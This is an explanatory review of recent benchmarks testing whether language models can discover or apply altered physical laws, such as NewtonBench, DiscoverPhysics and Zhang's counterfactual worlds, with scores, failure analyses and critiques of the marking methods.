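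The explanation is plausible but unproven. Zheng and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and they could compare exploratory phrases in only two models. Code may also hurt performance by taking the place of experiments, because a model could take only one action per turn. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 23 measurements per task on average without code and 14 with it. But fewer measurements can't fully explain the harm, since GPT-4.1 went from 81 to 31 with code and its accuracy more than tripled.

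The size of the effect varies too. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost ten percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 lost six. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini each lost less than three, which is not much more than the variation between runs. These results support the claim that code can hurt a capable model, but they are only weak evidence that it hurt the two best ones.

### How much of the law does the model already have?

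Wiemann and colleagues' criticism that physics benchmarks supply the relevant variables applies to NewtonBench, which gives the model an empty function with the inputs already listed, for example two masses and a distance. It also gives the model the physics of the rest of the system. Zheng and colleagues write that the test forces models to reason from first principles and that each task creates "a novel hypothetical universe." The altered laws are new, but "universe" is a stretch, because the rules for altering a law forbid new variables and every alteration only changes an operation or number in a known formula.

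Once the variables are known, the easier laws take little ingenuity to find. For F = G′ m₁m₂ / r^1.5, a solver can measure the force once, then measure it again with each input doubled in turn. Doubling either mass doubles the force, and doubling the distance divides the force by 2.83. If the readings are error-free and the solver assumes that the law is a product of powers, these four readings give every exponent.

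This method fails on the hard version, F = G′ (m₁ + m₂)² / r^1.5. Doubling the first mass multiplies the force by 2.25 if both masses start at 1, but by 3.64 if they start at 10 and 1. A product of powers would give the same factor both times, so the solver has to notice the mismatch and think of adding the masses.

The other half of the objection, that the altered laws keep the general form of the originals, is true of many easy laws but not of all the tasks. In one easy version of gravitation, the second mass has no effect, and the model has to discover this. Under Hooke's law, the force from a spring is proportional to its stretch, but one hard version has three terms, including one that grows as the stretch shrinks. In some altered laws of heat transfer, the heat grows without limit as the temperature difference approaches zero, which Zheng and colleagues class as a major violation of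 physical principles. For laws like these, knowing the original is as likely to mislead the model as to help it.

PhysGym, a test by Chen, Piekos and colleagues (2025), is designed to show when prior knowledge helps a model and when it harms it. It has 97 physics problems and varies how much the model is told in advance, from a description of the physical situation and variables with meaningful names to neither, so that a mass might appear only as an unexplained symbol. The hidden law stays the same, so any change in the score comes from the missing information. If the score fell without that information, it would mean that the model had been relying on knowledge of similar situations, while a rise would mean that this knowledge had been misleading it, as happened when GPT-4.1 reverted to the inverse-square law.

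A further step is to give the model no formula to fill in. The basic scene in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) is a simulated room with three movable balls and a grey tile that doesn't affect their motion. Fourteen other scenes each change one physical law. Because the room includes irrelevant details like the tile, the model must also work out what matters. DiscoverPhysics goes further and hides some parts of the system completely.

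### Scores from 2026

The newest model in NewtonBench's original results is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The best evidence on newer models comes from SciLaws-Bench, a test that Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* Its 118 problems come from six scientific disciplines and are based on formulas and data from current research instead of textbooks.

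Each problem comes in two forms. In the "real" form, the model gets existing data and tries to find a formula that predicts unseen data better than the published ones. The "parallel" form is closer to NewtonBench. Huang and colleagues take a published formula and add or change terms to make a hidden law. For example, they start from a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake and add a term for the energy that rock absorbs with distance. They then build a simulator that follows the hidden law, with random errors modelled on those in the real data. The model starts with no observations and chooses what to measure, within a fixed budget.

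In the parallel form, a model scores 50% for recovering the published formula, 75% if it also finds most of the added terms, and 100% for the complete structure. In the real form, the best published formula scores 50% for fit and a perfect predictor scores 100%. The table shows eight of the fourteen models.

| Model | Recovery of altered law (parallel) | Fit to real data | Scientific validity on real data |
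|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 72.5 | 51.3 | 82.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.7 | 48.9 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.3 | 50.1 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.4 | 46.1 | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0 | 44.9 | 80.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.1 | 40.1 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 44.7 | 40.7 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.5 | 20.6 | 56.0 |

GPT-6's score of 72.5% includes partial credit, so it is not the share of laws the model found. A model that recovered every published formula but none of the new terms would score 50%, and ten of the fourteen models scored between 42 and 53%. GPT-6 scored clearly above that range, so it must have found a good deal of the new structure. It scored 14 points higher than GPT-5.5, a statistically significant difference. All the models with adjustable reasoning effort ran at the medium setting, so these scores may understate what the best ones can do.

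The problems are also harder to answer from memory than textbook ones. Huang and colleagues gave each model only the names and descriptions of a problem's inputs and output, and asked for the published formula. They counted a formula as recalled if the model produced it in at least three of five tries. For 11 of the 118 problems, every model recalled the formula, and for 46, none did. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most formulas, 44%. Even so, SciLaws-Bench is open to the same objection as NewtonBench, since the model is told what the variables are and the hidden law is a variant of a published one.

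A good fit was a poor guide to whether a formula made scientific sense. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more valid only 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half, barely better than chance. On one problem in nuclear physics, a model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that does not exist.

The models often generated a better law than the one they submitted. Huang and colleagues scored the candidate formulas each model generated and found that weaker models produced laws as good as those of the leading models but submitted worse ones. Running a model several times and having it pick its own best answer achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

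NewtonBench failures from 2026 fit this pattern. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran NewtonBench on three lighter models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Glimmer 30B. They examined the failures of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and found that the most common error was a claim that the model's own data did not support, such as a misread or invented result. In about a quarter of the failures, the model recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis.

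Yu and colleagues then changed the harness, the software that feeds a model observations and manages its memory. The new harness records every hypothesis along with the experiments that support or contradict it, has the model compare four candidates whenever it proposes a law, and makes it review the whole record before its final answer. With the same limits on experiments and no further training, this raised symbolic accuracy on NewtonBench by up to 19.9% relative to the best of three other harnesses. An improvement of that size would take a model from finding half of the laws to finding about 60%.

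## Can models discover laws whose ingredients are hidden?

In NewtonBench, Zheng and colleagues told the models at the start which quantities each law involved. DiscoverPhysics, which Wiemann and colleagues published in May 2026, provides no such list, so a model has to observe particles moving through a simulated world and work out what is acting on them and how strongly.

### How DiscoverPhysics works

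The test has 22 worlds. The opening instructions ask the model to find a world's law by experiment and warn that the physics may differ from ours. They don't mention hidden particles or give the form of the law.

The model then has up to 16 rounds. In each round it sets up test particles and chooses when to measure them, and the simulator returns their positions and velocities, with random errors of about 5% in the positions. The model can also propose a law and use a fitting tool to find the constants that best match the data so far.

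At the end, the model submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts how particles move. The program can leave up to five constants for the fitting tool to set. Wiemann and colleagues score the program on new test particles by dividing the average squared distance between the predicted and true positions by the variance of the true positions. A perfect program scores 0, and one that always predicted the average position would score 1.

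Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the explanation from 0 to 10 using a rubric that people wrote for that world, and the score is then rescaled to between 0 and 1. In one world, for example, an attraction fades exponentially with distance. To get full marks, the model must identify this exponential fading, estimate its range to within about a factor of two, and say what each of the particles' two adjustable properties does. A model that describes a generic power law gets at most 6 out of 10.

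The pass rule is fairly lenient on prediction and strict on explanation. To pass a world, a model needs a prediction error below 0.1 and an explanation score of at least 0.9. The error is based on squared distances, and the square root of 0.1 is 0.32, so a typical miss can be as large as 32% of the spread in the positions. Wiemann and colleagues nevertheless describe the threshold as a 10% error.

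Half of the worlds are public:

| World | What the model has to find |
|---|---|
| Gravity | An attraction that falls as 1/r |
| Coulomb | An attraction that falls as 1/r² |
| Yukawa | An attraction that fades exponentially at long range |
| Fractional | An attraction with an unusual dependence on distance |
| Circle | The same kind of attraction among a ring of particles |
| Three species | 30 particles of three kinds that look alike, one of them repulsive |
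| Dark matter | 10 invisible particles among 20 visible ones |
| Ether | A central attraction plus a steady drift in one direction |
| Hubble | A central attraction plus an outward push that grows with distance |
| Oscillator | A force that alternates between attraction and repulsion |
| Extra dimensions | A force that falls as 1/r far away but as 1/r² close up |

Few of these ideas are new to physics. For example, Newton's gravity would fall as 1/r in a flat, two-dimensional world, and Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a 1/r attraction as two-dimensional gravity in one of its runs. Recall therefore helps in DiscoverPhysics, but the model still has to work out which idea, or mixture of ideas, explains the motion it observes.

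### What the models scored

Wiemann and colleagues tested eleven models and gave each five attempts at every world. The table shows the seven models that passed at least one world. Pass rates are percentages of the 22 worlds, and a world counts as passed in five attempts if any of the five succeeds.

| Model | Explanation score | Prediction error | Passed in one attempt | Passed in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
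| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.24 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

Only Claude Opus 4.7 passed about half of the 22 worlds, and it needed five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 8 in five attempts, and the best open models passed 2. Wiemann and colleagues' summary that the strongest models pass about half of the worlds is therefore true of only one model.

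Claude Opus 4.7 passed 29 of its 110 runs (26.4%). All 29 passes were in 11 of the 22 worlds, where it succeeded slightly more than half the time. Counting the best of five attempts also assumes that somebody can tell which attempt is right. Scientists facing an unknown law could test each program's predictions against new measurements, but they would have no rubric for grading the explanations.

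Both leading models ran at their default reasoning effort, which was high for Claude Opus 4.7 and medium for GPT-5.5, so they might have scored better at higher settings. Their ranking is also uncertain, because GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 24 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### A run that measured too early

In the oscillator world, a fixed particle attracts a test particle at first, repels it two time units later, and attracts it again after four. The strength of the pull follows cos(πt/2), where t is the time. Suppose the test particle starts at rest with an acceleration of 1, far enough from the source that the distance between them hardly changes. We can compare how far it has moved from its starting point with how far a constant pull would have taken it:

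| Time | Constant pull | Alternating force |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 0 |

For about the first half of a time unit, the two forces give almost the same result, so measurement errors would hide the difference. By time 4, the particle is either far away or back where it started.

Wiemann and colleagues describe two runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in this world that differed only in the random seed. Both began with a broad sweep of positions and times. In the successful run, the model noticed that the velocities oscillated. It measured over much longer times in the second round, concluded in the third that the force depended on time, and submitted the correct law in the fourth.

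In the other run, the model looked at the early part of the same kind of data and guessed a constant force that falls as 1/r. It then measured at very short times, where that guess works. When a request to fit the constants failed with an error, the model measured at even shorter times. It confidently submitted the wrong law in round 5, with 11 rounds unused. Every measurement after the first round agreed with its hypothesis because it had stopped measuring where the hypothesis could fail.

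### Do the models choose their experiments well?

Both leading models did worse when the program picked the starting conditions at random than when they chose their own, and Claude Opus 4.7's performance dropped more. Open models did about equally well either way, which suggests that they made little use of being able to choose.

The leading models also differed in how much they gained from extra rounds. Wiemann and colleagues allowed them 2, 4, 8 or 16. GPT-5.5 led on explanation and prediction at 2, 4 and 8 rounds. After the fourth round, its predictions became more precise, but its explanations and pass rate hardly improved. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on all three measures with every increase and overtook GPT-5.5 on explanation at 16 rounds. The comparison stopped there, so it is unknown whether Claude would have kept improving.

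Wiemann and colleagues tried larger measurement errors in two worlds, and in one of them the errors did less harm than one might expect. In the Yukawa world, which has two particles, explanation scores collapsed once the noise exceeded 20%, but in the ether world, which has 26, Claude Opus 4.7 still explained the law well at 50% noise. In one of these runs, after two identical experiments gave very different positions, it considered whether the cause was noise or chaotic motion and decided to run longer experiments and average many repeats. In NewtonBench, GPT-5-mini lost accuracy at far lower noise levels.

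### Why the two best models failed

Wiemann and colleagues examined every public-world run in which either of the two leading models missed the prediction threshold. Claude Opus 4.7 missed it in 30 of 55 runs and GPT-5.5 in 20. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 summarise each failure and assign it one main cause from a list they had written beforehand.

| Main cause of the failure | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
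|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Program broke down when particles came very close | 2 | 8 |
| Experiments did not separate rival hypotheses | 8 | 1 |
| Program did not match the model's own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored warning signs from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
| Stopped experimenting too early | 3 | 0 |

These counts are rough because one model classified all the failures, including its own, and many runs went wrong in more than one way. The oscillator failure above, for instance, involves both poorly chosen experiments and stopping too early.

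Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 predicted well in any run on four of the eleven worlds. GPT-5.5's 20 runs on those worlds were its only failures. In the three-species world, every submitted law treated all the particles as the same kind. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that individual particles pulled with different strengths, but it discarded the result as overfitting (fitting a law to chance patterns in the data).

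The most telling failure was in the dark matter world, where neither model suggested invisible particles in any run. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 measured accelerations 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could produce, and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic close encounters. Physicists proposed dark matter to explain a similar discrepancy. The models' training text must discuss dark matter at length, so they must have known the concept but failed to connect it with the data.

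GPT-5.5's failures in the Coulomb world are much weaker evidence about its ability to discover laws. It found the correct inverse-square force in four of its five runs, but one of the test particles heads straight for the source. The formula gives an infinite force at zero distance, so the simulator softens the force there by an amount hidden from the model. One of GPT-5.5's programs left out the softening and sent the particle 252 units away, and another used the wrong amount. Up to 8 of its 20 failures were numerical errors like these, so its prediction failures overstate how often it got the law wrong.

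### How a model can predict well and explain badly

GPT-5.5's average prediction error was a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's, but it passed fewer worlds. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a sign that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and adjust its constants instead of rethinking the law.

A run by DeepSeek-R1 in the Yukawa world shows how a wrong law can seem right. The model proposed a force that falls as distance to the power 1.5. Under such a law, the force falls by the same factor each time the distance doubles. With the true law's range of 2 units, the factors are quite different:

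| Distance doubles from | True force falls by a factor of | Proposed force falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 to 4 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 4 to 8 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

The proposed law is almost perfect at distances between 1 and 2, so test particles that stayed in that range would not reveal its error. But it omits the exponential fading, and the judge gave the explanation 3 out of 10. A program with several adjustable constants can approximate the true law over an even wider range.

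Part of the gap between GPT-5.5's predictions and explanations comes from how the researchers calculate the scores. They combine errors across worlds with a geometric mean, so errors of 0.00001 and 1 average to about 0.003. Extreme precision in one world can therefore offset a complete failure in another, but it earns no extra passes. The two models' average explanation scores, 0.59 and 0.61, are also too close to show that either explains better.

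The explanation mark may sometimes depend on vocabulary too. In the fractional world, Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law that predicted the motion almost perfectly. The judge gave it 5 out of 10 because it didn't identify the fractional Laplacian, the mathematical operation that produces the world's force. With an exponent of one half, that operation gives exactly an inverse-square force in two dimensions, with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.16, close to Qwen3.5's fitted value of 0.17. If the world uses that exponent, Qwen3.5 had the right law and lost half the marks for not naming the operation behind it.

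The judge isn't always so literal. In the Hubble world, it gave Claude Opus 4.7 full marks for describing an outward push that grows with distance, even though the model didn't call it a Hubble flow. The gap between prediction and explanation is real in cases like the Yukawa run, but its measured size depends on how each rubric scores equivalent descriptions.

### How much weight the scores can bear

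All the explanation marks come from one judge, which belongs to the same model family as the top-scoring model. Wiemann and colleagues point out that this judge gave higher marks to GPT-5.5's explanations at 2, 4 and 8 rounds, which would be unlikely if it were biased towards Claude models. This is reasonable evidence against crude favouritism, but a check against human markers, like the one Zheng and colleagues ran for NewtonBench, would be better.

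The researchers admit that both thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. They also designed every world by hand, so the test is small and reflects their idea of what is unusual. With 22 worlds, passing one more raises the five-attempt score by 4.5 percentage points.

They report no scores for people either, so we can't tell whether a physics student given the same 16 rounds would pass more or fewer worlds than Claude Opus 4.7. A score of 50% therefore doesn't show that models are worse than people at this kind of discovery.

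### Later results

Zhao, Li and colleagues found in *EvoSCM* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, passed 34.8% of worlds in one attempt and 63.6% in five. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. They write that the test covers 22 worlds, but all their five-attempt scores are multiples of 1/11, which suggests that they used only the 11 public ones. GPT-5.5 also scored much lower in their test than in the earlier results, passing 7.3% in one attempt and 27.3% in five. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than GPT-5.5 under the same conditions.

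Zhao and colleagues' main result is that their harness raised the share of worlds GPT-5.5 passes in one attempt from 7.3% to 56.4%. The harness makes the model keep several rival hypotheses, each written out as a set of causes, equations and constants. The model looks for the experiment on which the hypotheses' predictions differ most, and records those predictions before seeing the result. It then revises the hypotheses that failed and checks the new versions against all the earlier data.

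Much of that gain came from the choice of experiments. When Zhao and colleagues kept the rest of the harness but picked experiments at random, the average explanation score fell from 75% to 47%, slightly below GPT-5.5's score without the harness. The harness's instructions also include a hint. They list adding or removing an unseen variable as a possible revision, a step that the models in the dark matter world never took. GPT-5.5 evidently had more ability than its unaided score showed, but to use that ability it needed a procedure that someone else had designed.

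*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a newer model. In this system, a model writes down lessons from its successful and failed experiments and consults them in later attempts. GPT-6 Astra used it to reach 100% and 76% on the two hardest levels of a set of physics puzzles, where unaided models almost never succeed. The puzzles test whether a model can apply physics precisely, so these scores don't show that it can find an unfamiliar law.

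### When nobody says there is a law to find

DiscoverPhysics hides the law's ingredients but tells the model to look for a law. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, from October 2026, also removes that instruction. The model can push, throw and carry balls in a simulated room and build its own measuring devices, but its only instructions are to explore freely and report what it learns. A discovery counts if the report states the altered law correctly, including when it applies, and the model's experiments support every claim.

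GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and the other eleven models made none. Nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's reports had good experimental support, but most identified the law only in part. In one, it showed that two red balls attract each other but did not establish how the attraction changes with distance. Claude Opus 5 named the right law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence.

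The models often saw an anomaly but did not follow it up. In one scene, a constant force drives the red ball north, and any push or throw suspends the force for ten units of time. Both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the ball start moving again by itself. GPT-6 Astra postponed its planned test, measured the delay and found the rule, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued with its original plan.

The missing instruction explains only part of the low scores. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue to each scene, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 made no difference, because the model stopped after about 40 either way. A language model judged all the reports. The researchers tested no people, so these rates also lack a human baseline.

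## Can models work within physics that contradicts their training?

A model may be given evidence of an unfamiliar law, or even state that law correctly, and still answer with the physics it learned in training. We call this a relapse into standard physics. GPT-4.1 relapsed in NewtonBench when it submitted the inverse-square law even though its own measurements contradicted it. Zhang designed a study to expose this failure, using three worlds that conflict with modern physics: the F = mv world described earlier, a world that follows Aristotle's mechanics, and "Decay World", where every measurable quantity fades at the same rate.

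### How the test works

Zhang ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five times each in every world, which makes 15 trials per world. A trial has four stages:

- Induction: the model reads 10 or 12 observations in everyday language and proposes the smallest set of rules that explains them.
- Formulation: it rewrites its rules so that somebody else could apply them.
- Prediction: it applies the rewritten rules to five new situations.
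- Review: it looks for mistakes in its three earlier answers.

Each stage takes place in a new session. After the first stage, the model receives its own earlier answers, but not the observations or the reasoning behind those answers.

The instructions also ban certain physics words. In the F = mv world, these are velocity, acceleration, inertia, momentum, mass, gravity, friction and energy, along with the names of physicists. Writing "there is no acceleration" breaks the ban, because denying a concept counts as using it. The ban is meant to make the model describe the world it is given instead of relying on textbook physics.

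In the Aristotelian world, heavier bodies fall faster, a cart stops once nobody pushes it, flames rise by nature, and the heavens follow different rules. This theory appears many times in the models' training data, nearly always as an example of a mistake. In Decay World, every directly measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second. A pendulum's swing, the temperature of a sealed cup, the spin of a top and the radius of an orbit all shrink at this rate, with no friction or heat loss to explain it.

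Zhang fixed the prompts and marking criteria before each round and locked the file so that any later change would be visible. A Claude model and a GPT model each marked every answer. If they disagreed on more than 25% of the answers in a round, a person settled the disputed cases. Disagreement passed that threshold in all three worlds.

To pass a trial, a model had to pass induction, formulation and every prediction. In the first two worlds, its rules also had to be well organised, without repetition or unsupported claims. The review did not affect whether a model passed.

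### Where the models failed

The table shows how many of the 15 trials passed each part.

| Part of the trial | F = mv | Aristotelian | Decay World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Formulation | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| All predictions | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| Organisation of the rules | 11 | 15 | Not marked |
| Everything required | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In the F = mv world, Claude passed three of its five trials, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini one. Claude found the rules every time but twice dropped or distorted one when it rewrote them. GPT-5.5 got all the physics right in every trial and failed three only because its rules were badly organised. Gemini passed induction only once.

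GPT-5.5 passed four times in the Aristotelian world, Claude twice and Gemini never. Four of the five induction failures there were Gemini's, although Zhang describes induction as the shared difficulty. In Decay World, Claude passed induction four times, GPT-5.5 twice and Gemini once. Models most often failed because they did not state that a single rate covers every kind of system.

The models were poor at noticing their own errors. Thirty of the 45 trials contained a failure in one of the first three stages, and in 22 of those the model's review reported no error. It missed the failure in 5 of 6 such trials in the F = mv world, 7 of 9 in the Aristotelian world and 10 of 15 in Decay World. Some of these errors were hard to catch, since a model can't easily tell that its rules leave out an observation it no longer has. But the review also covered whether the predictions followed from the model's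 own rules, and the model had everything it needed to check that.

### Right direction, wrong ratio

Decay World's prediction stage included four numerical questions, so the 15 trials produced 60 numerical predictions. All 60 had the right direction of change, but 23 had the wrong ratio.

One question concerns a flywheel that starts at 200 radians per second. After 100 seconds in Decay World, its spin should be 200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 73. According to Zhang, the models that got such questions wrong had most often assumed that energy was fading and worked out the measured quantity from that. The energy of a spinning wheel is proportional to the square of its spin, so if the energy falls by 1%, the spin falls by only about 0.5%. We can compare the results:

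| Assumption | Spin after 100 seconds |
|---|---|
| Spin loses 1% a second | 73 |
| Energy loses 1% a second | 121 |
| Nothing is lost, as in ordinary physics without friction | 200 |

A model that answers 121 has allowed for the wheel slowing down but has used a standard energy formula to calculate how much. That contradicts one of the original observations, in which a top that starts at 100 radians per second slows to 60.5 after 50 seconds. The energy formula would give about 78.

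This is a subtler relapse than answering 200, and Zhang treats it as the study's main finding. However, a wrong ratio could also come from a wrong rule, because the model bases its predictions on the rules it wrote earlier. Only three of the 15 trials passed both induction and formulation before failing on prediction, and these are the clearest evidence that a model can state the right rule and still calculate with the wrong one.

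At least one of the expected answers is also debatable. Zhang expects an orbit with a radius of 1 metre to shrink to 0.55 metres in 60 seconds, but none of the observations gives a rate for orbits. Gravity in Decay World is otherwise supposed to be normal, and under normal gravity a body speeds up as its orbit shrinks, so its radius and speed can't both fall by 1% a second. A solver that applies the 1% loss to the body's angular momentum (mass times speed times radius) and then uses ordinary gravity gets about 0.30 metres. That answer would count as a wrong ratio, although it follows from a reasonable reading of the observations.

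### How much of the failure comes from the marking?

The all-or-nothing rule explains much of the low score in Decay World. The models got 62% of the numerical predictions there right. If the errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would get all four questions right about 14% of the time, or in roughly two trials out of 15. One trial passed the prediction stage. Models can therefore score 0 out of 15 even when they get most individual predictions right.

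In the F = mv world, six trials passed, and nine would have passed if the organisation of the rules had not counted. The organisation score depends heavily on the prompt. Zhang first ran the test without asking for the smallest set of rules, and GPT-5.5 failed on organisation every time. Adding one paragraph to the prompt doubled the number of well-organised answers in the F = mv world.

Zhang writes that Gemini reverted to F = ma in the four trials where it failed induction. Yet in three of those four, it then made every prediction correctly for an F = mv world, using only its own rules. A model that had reverted to F = ma would have predicted that a steadily pushed block speeds up. More likely, Gemini's rules contained most of the right physics but used a banned word or missed a required condition.

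The word ban certainly caught some harmless language. *PhysLit*, the study's public code page (dongzhang84, 2026; the username is Zhang's), lists "dense" and "forceful" among the modern concepts that models used in the first Aristotelian round. People described things as dense long before Newton, so a model that uses the word has not necessarily reasoned with modern physics, though it has broken, or nearly broken, an instruction.

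A deeper problem with the Aristotelian world is that all 12 observations are also true in our world. An iron ball dropped through air does land before a dried pea, and a pebble does sink slowly in honey. A solver therefore can't learn from the observations that Newton's laws are wrong, and its only reason to abandon those laws is the wording of the task.

Some of the expected predictions require knowledge of Aristotle. One question is what happens to a feather released in a chamber with no air. The expected answer is that such a chamber can't exist, because Aristotle rejected the vacuum, but nothing in the observations suggests this. Claude predicted that the feather would fall straight down, which was marked wrong. Claude's answer seems the better inference from the observation that thick substances slow a falling body more than thin ones.

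In another failure, Gemini twice predicted that an arrow would drop straight down as soon as it left the bow. It overextended the rule that motion stops without a mover and did not account for the observation about arrows. Zhang lists this among the leaks of Newtonian physics, but it isn't one, because under Newton's laws the arrow would keep flying.

The judges also made mistakes. In the first audited round for each world, the human auditor agreed with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputed cases from the Aristotelian world but only 2 of 12 from the F = mv world. In Decay World, 16 of the GPT judge's 18 disputed verdicts relied on a banned word that was not in the answer or not on the list. The audit corrected these errors, but it covered only cases where the judges disagreed, so any mistake both judges made went uncaught. The judges also came from the same model families as Claude and GPT-5.5,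 and Gemini, the only model without a judge from its own family, scored lowest. Zhang acknowledges the possible bias but did not measure it.

### What five trials and one author can establish

Five trials are too few to rank the models within a world. A model with a true pass rate of 50% would pass at least four of five trials 19% of the time, and at most one just as often, so GPT-5.5's lead over Claude in the Aristotelian world could easily be chance. The larger patterns are less likely to be chance. Across all three worlds, Gemini passed induction in 3 of 15 trials, compared with 13 for Claude and 12 for GPT-5.5. If Decay World were no harder than either of the others, a split of six passes to none would also be unlikely, with a probability of about 2%.

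The study is a preprint by a single author, who chose the worlds, the expected answers and the marking criteria. The paper names no independent auditor and contains small inconsistencies. For example, it reports three organisation failures for GPT-5.5 in the F = mv world in one place and two in another. But Zhang has published every prompt, answer and verdict, so readers can check individual cases. Zhang reports that the first round cost about 14 dollars to run, and others could repeat it with new judges and more trials. The raw answers are more reliable than the pass rates, and the explanations of why each model failed are the least reliable.

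### Learning an impossible law from videos

In *InPhyRe Discovers*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) tested whether models that read images can infer an altered physical law from demonstrations. They generated videos of coloured blocks, cylinders and balls colliding in ways that break the laws of mechanics. The model sees two or three demonstration videos, each with a question and its answer. It then sees the first frame of a new video and chooses what will happen from four options.

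The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the five commercial models. The figures in brackets are the same model's scores on matching collisions that obey real physics.

| Altered collision | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object hits another of equal mass and keeps its speed | 5 (74) | 17 (37) | 71 (92) |
| An object's vertical speed rises when it hits a wall | 32 (93) | 34 (47) | 98 (99) |
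| Red objects, and no others, pass through things | 7 (74) | 16 (37) | 11 (92) |
| An object takes on the appearance of the one it hits | 52 (74) | 68 (37) | 98 (92) |

Guessing among four options would give 25%. GPT-4.1 Mini got only 5% on the first row, so it must have tended to choose a particular wrong answer, presumably the one that real physics gives, as we would expect from a relapse. Sreekumar and Boddeti conclude that the commercial models failed in every scenario except one about rotation, but this understates Gemini 2 Flash's performance, since it got 98% in two others.

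However, high scores don't show that a model learned the law by watching. In tests on 13 open models, the researchers replaced the demonstration videos with frames from unrelated ones and kept the questions and answers. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 87% of model-scenario combinations. The models were mostly following the pattern in the written answers. When the researchers kept the videos and removed the correct answers, almost every model did much worse.

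Ten people also took the test, without written answers to help them. They usually saw one demonstration per scenario and answered one question about it. They scored above 90% in many scenarios but had more trouble with the rules about red objects and with the change of appearance. Few studies in this field include a human comparison, but this one is small enough that one person's answer changes a score by ten percentage points.

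The low scores may reflect weak vision as much as weak induction. Without demonstrations, the open models exceeded 80% in only 6 of 39 tests on ordinary collisions. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and most are small, so we can't infer from the results how a current leading model would do.

### When the examiner states the law

*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) tells models the altered law, so they don't have to discover it. Three of its 21 prompts concern counterfactual physics. One describes a universe where gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, and asks what happens when a planet is pushed to twice its distance from its star. The force should fall to an eighth, but a model that uses the real inverse-square law would give a quarter. Another prompt makes the speed of light depend on gravity,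 and the third fills space with a substance that carries sound.

Claude Opus 4.1 marked each answer from 0 to 3. A 3 required applying the new law correctly, and an answer that fell back on real physics got 1. Pei and colleagues then rescaled the totals so that a perfect score was 1. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok-4 and Qwen3-235B all got perfect scores. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 itself scored 0.89, having each lost one mark out of nine, and Huawei's Pangu Ultra scored 0.67.

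These scores contradict the paper's conclusion. Pei and colleagues write that no model was perfect and that models' understanding of the world is "brittle", but five of the nine large models received perfect scores in the appendix reports. The conference they submitted to required an AI as primary author, and Gemini 2.5 Pro led the data analysis and drafted the text. Whatever caused the contradiction, the reported scores are better evidence than the conclusion.

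Even so, three prompts are a very small test, and recall could help with them. Physics textbooks cover inverse-cube forces, and Qwen3-235B's answer cited Bertrand's theorem, a known result about which forces produce closed orbits. The paper's main example is another prompt, in which gravity is twice as strong and the model has to predict whether an iron ball or a feather lands first in a vacuum. They land together whatever the strength of gravity, so a model can get this right by reciting the textbook answer.

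### Are stated laws easier than inferred ones?

The scores suggest that they are, but the studies differ too much for a direct comparison. They tested different models, and Pei and colleagues gave partial credit on a few short questions, while Zhang marked a whole trial as failed for one mistake. Stating the law also doesn't guarantee success. GPT-4 was told it was working in base nine and still got most of its additions wrong when given no examples.

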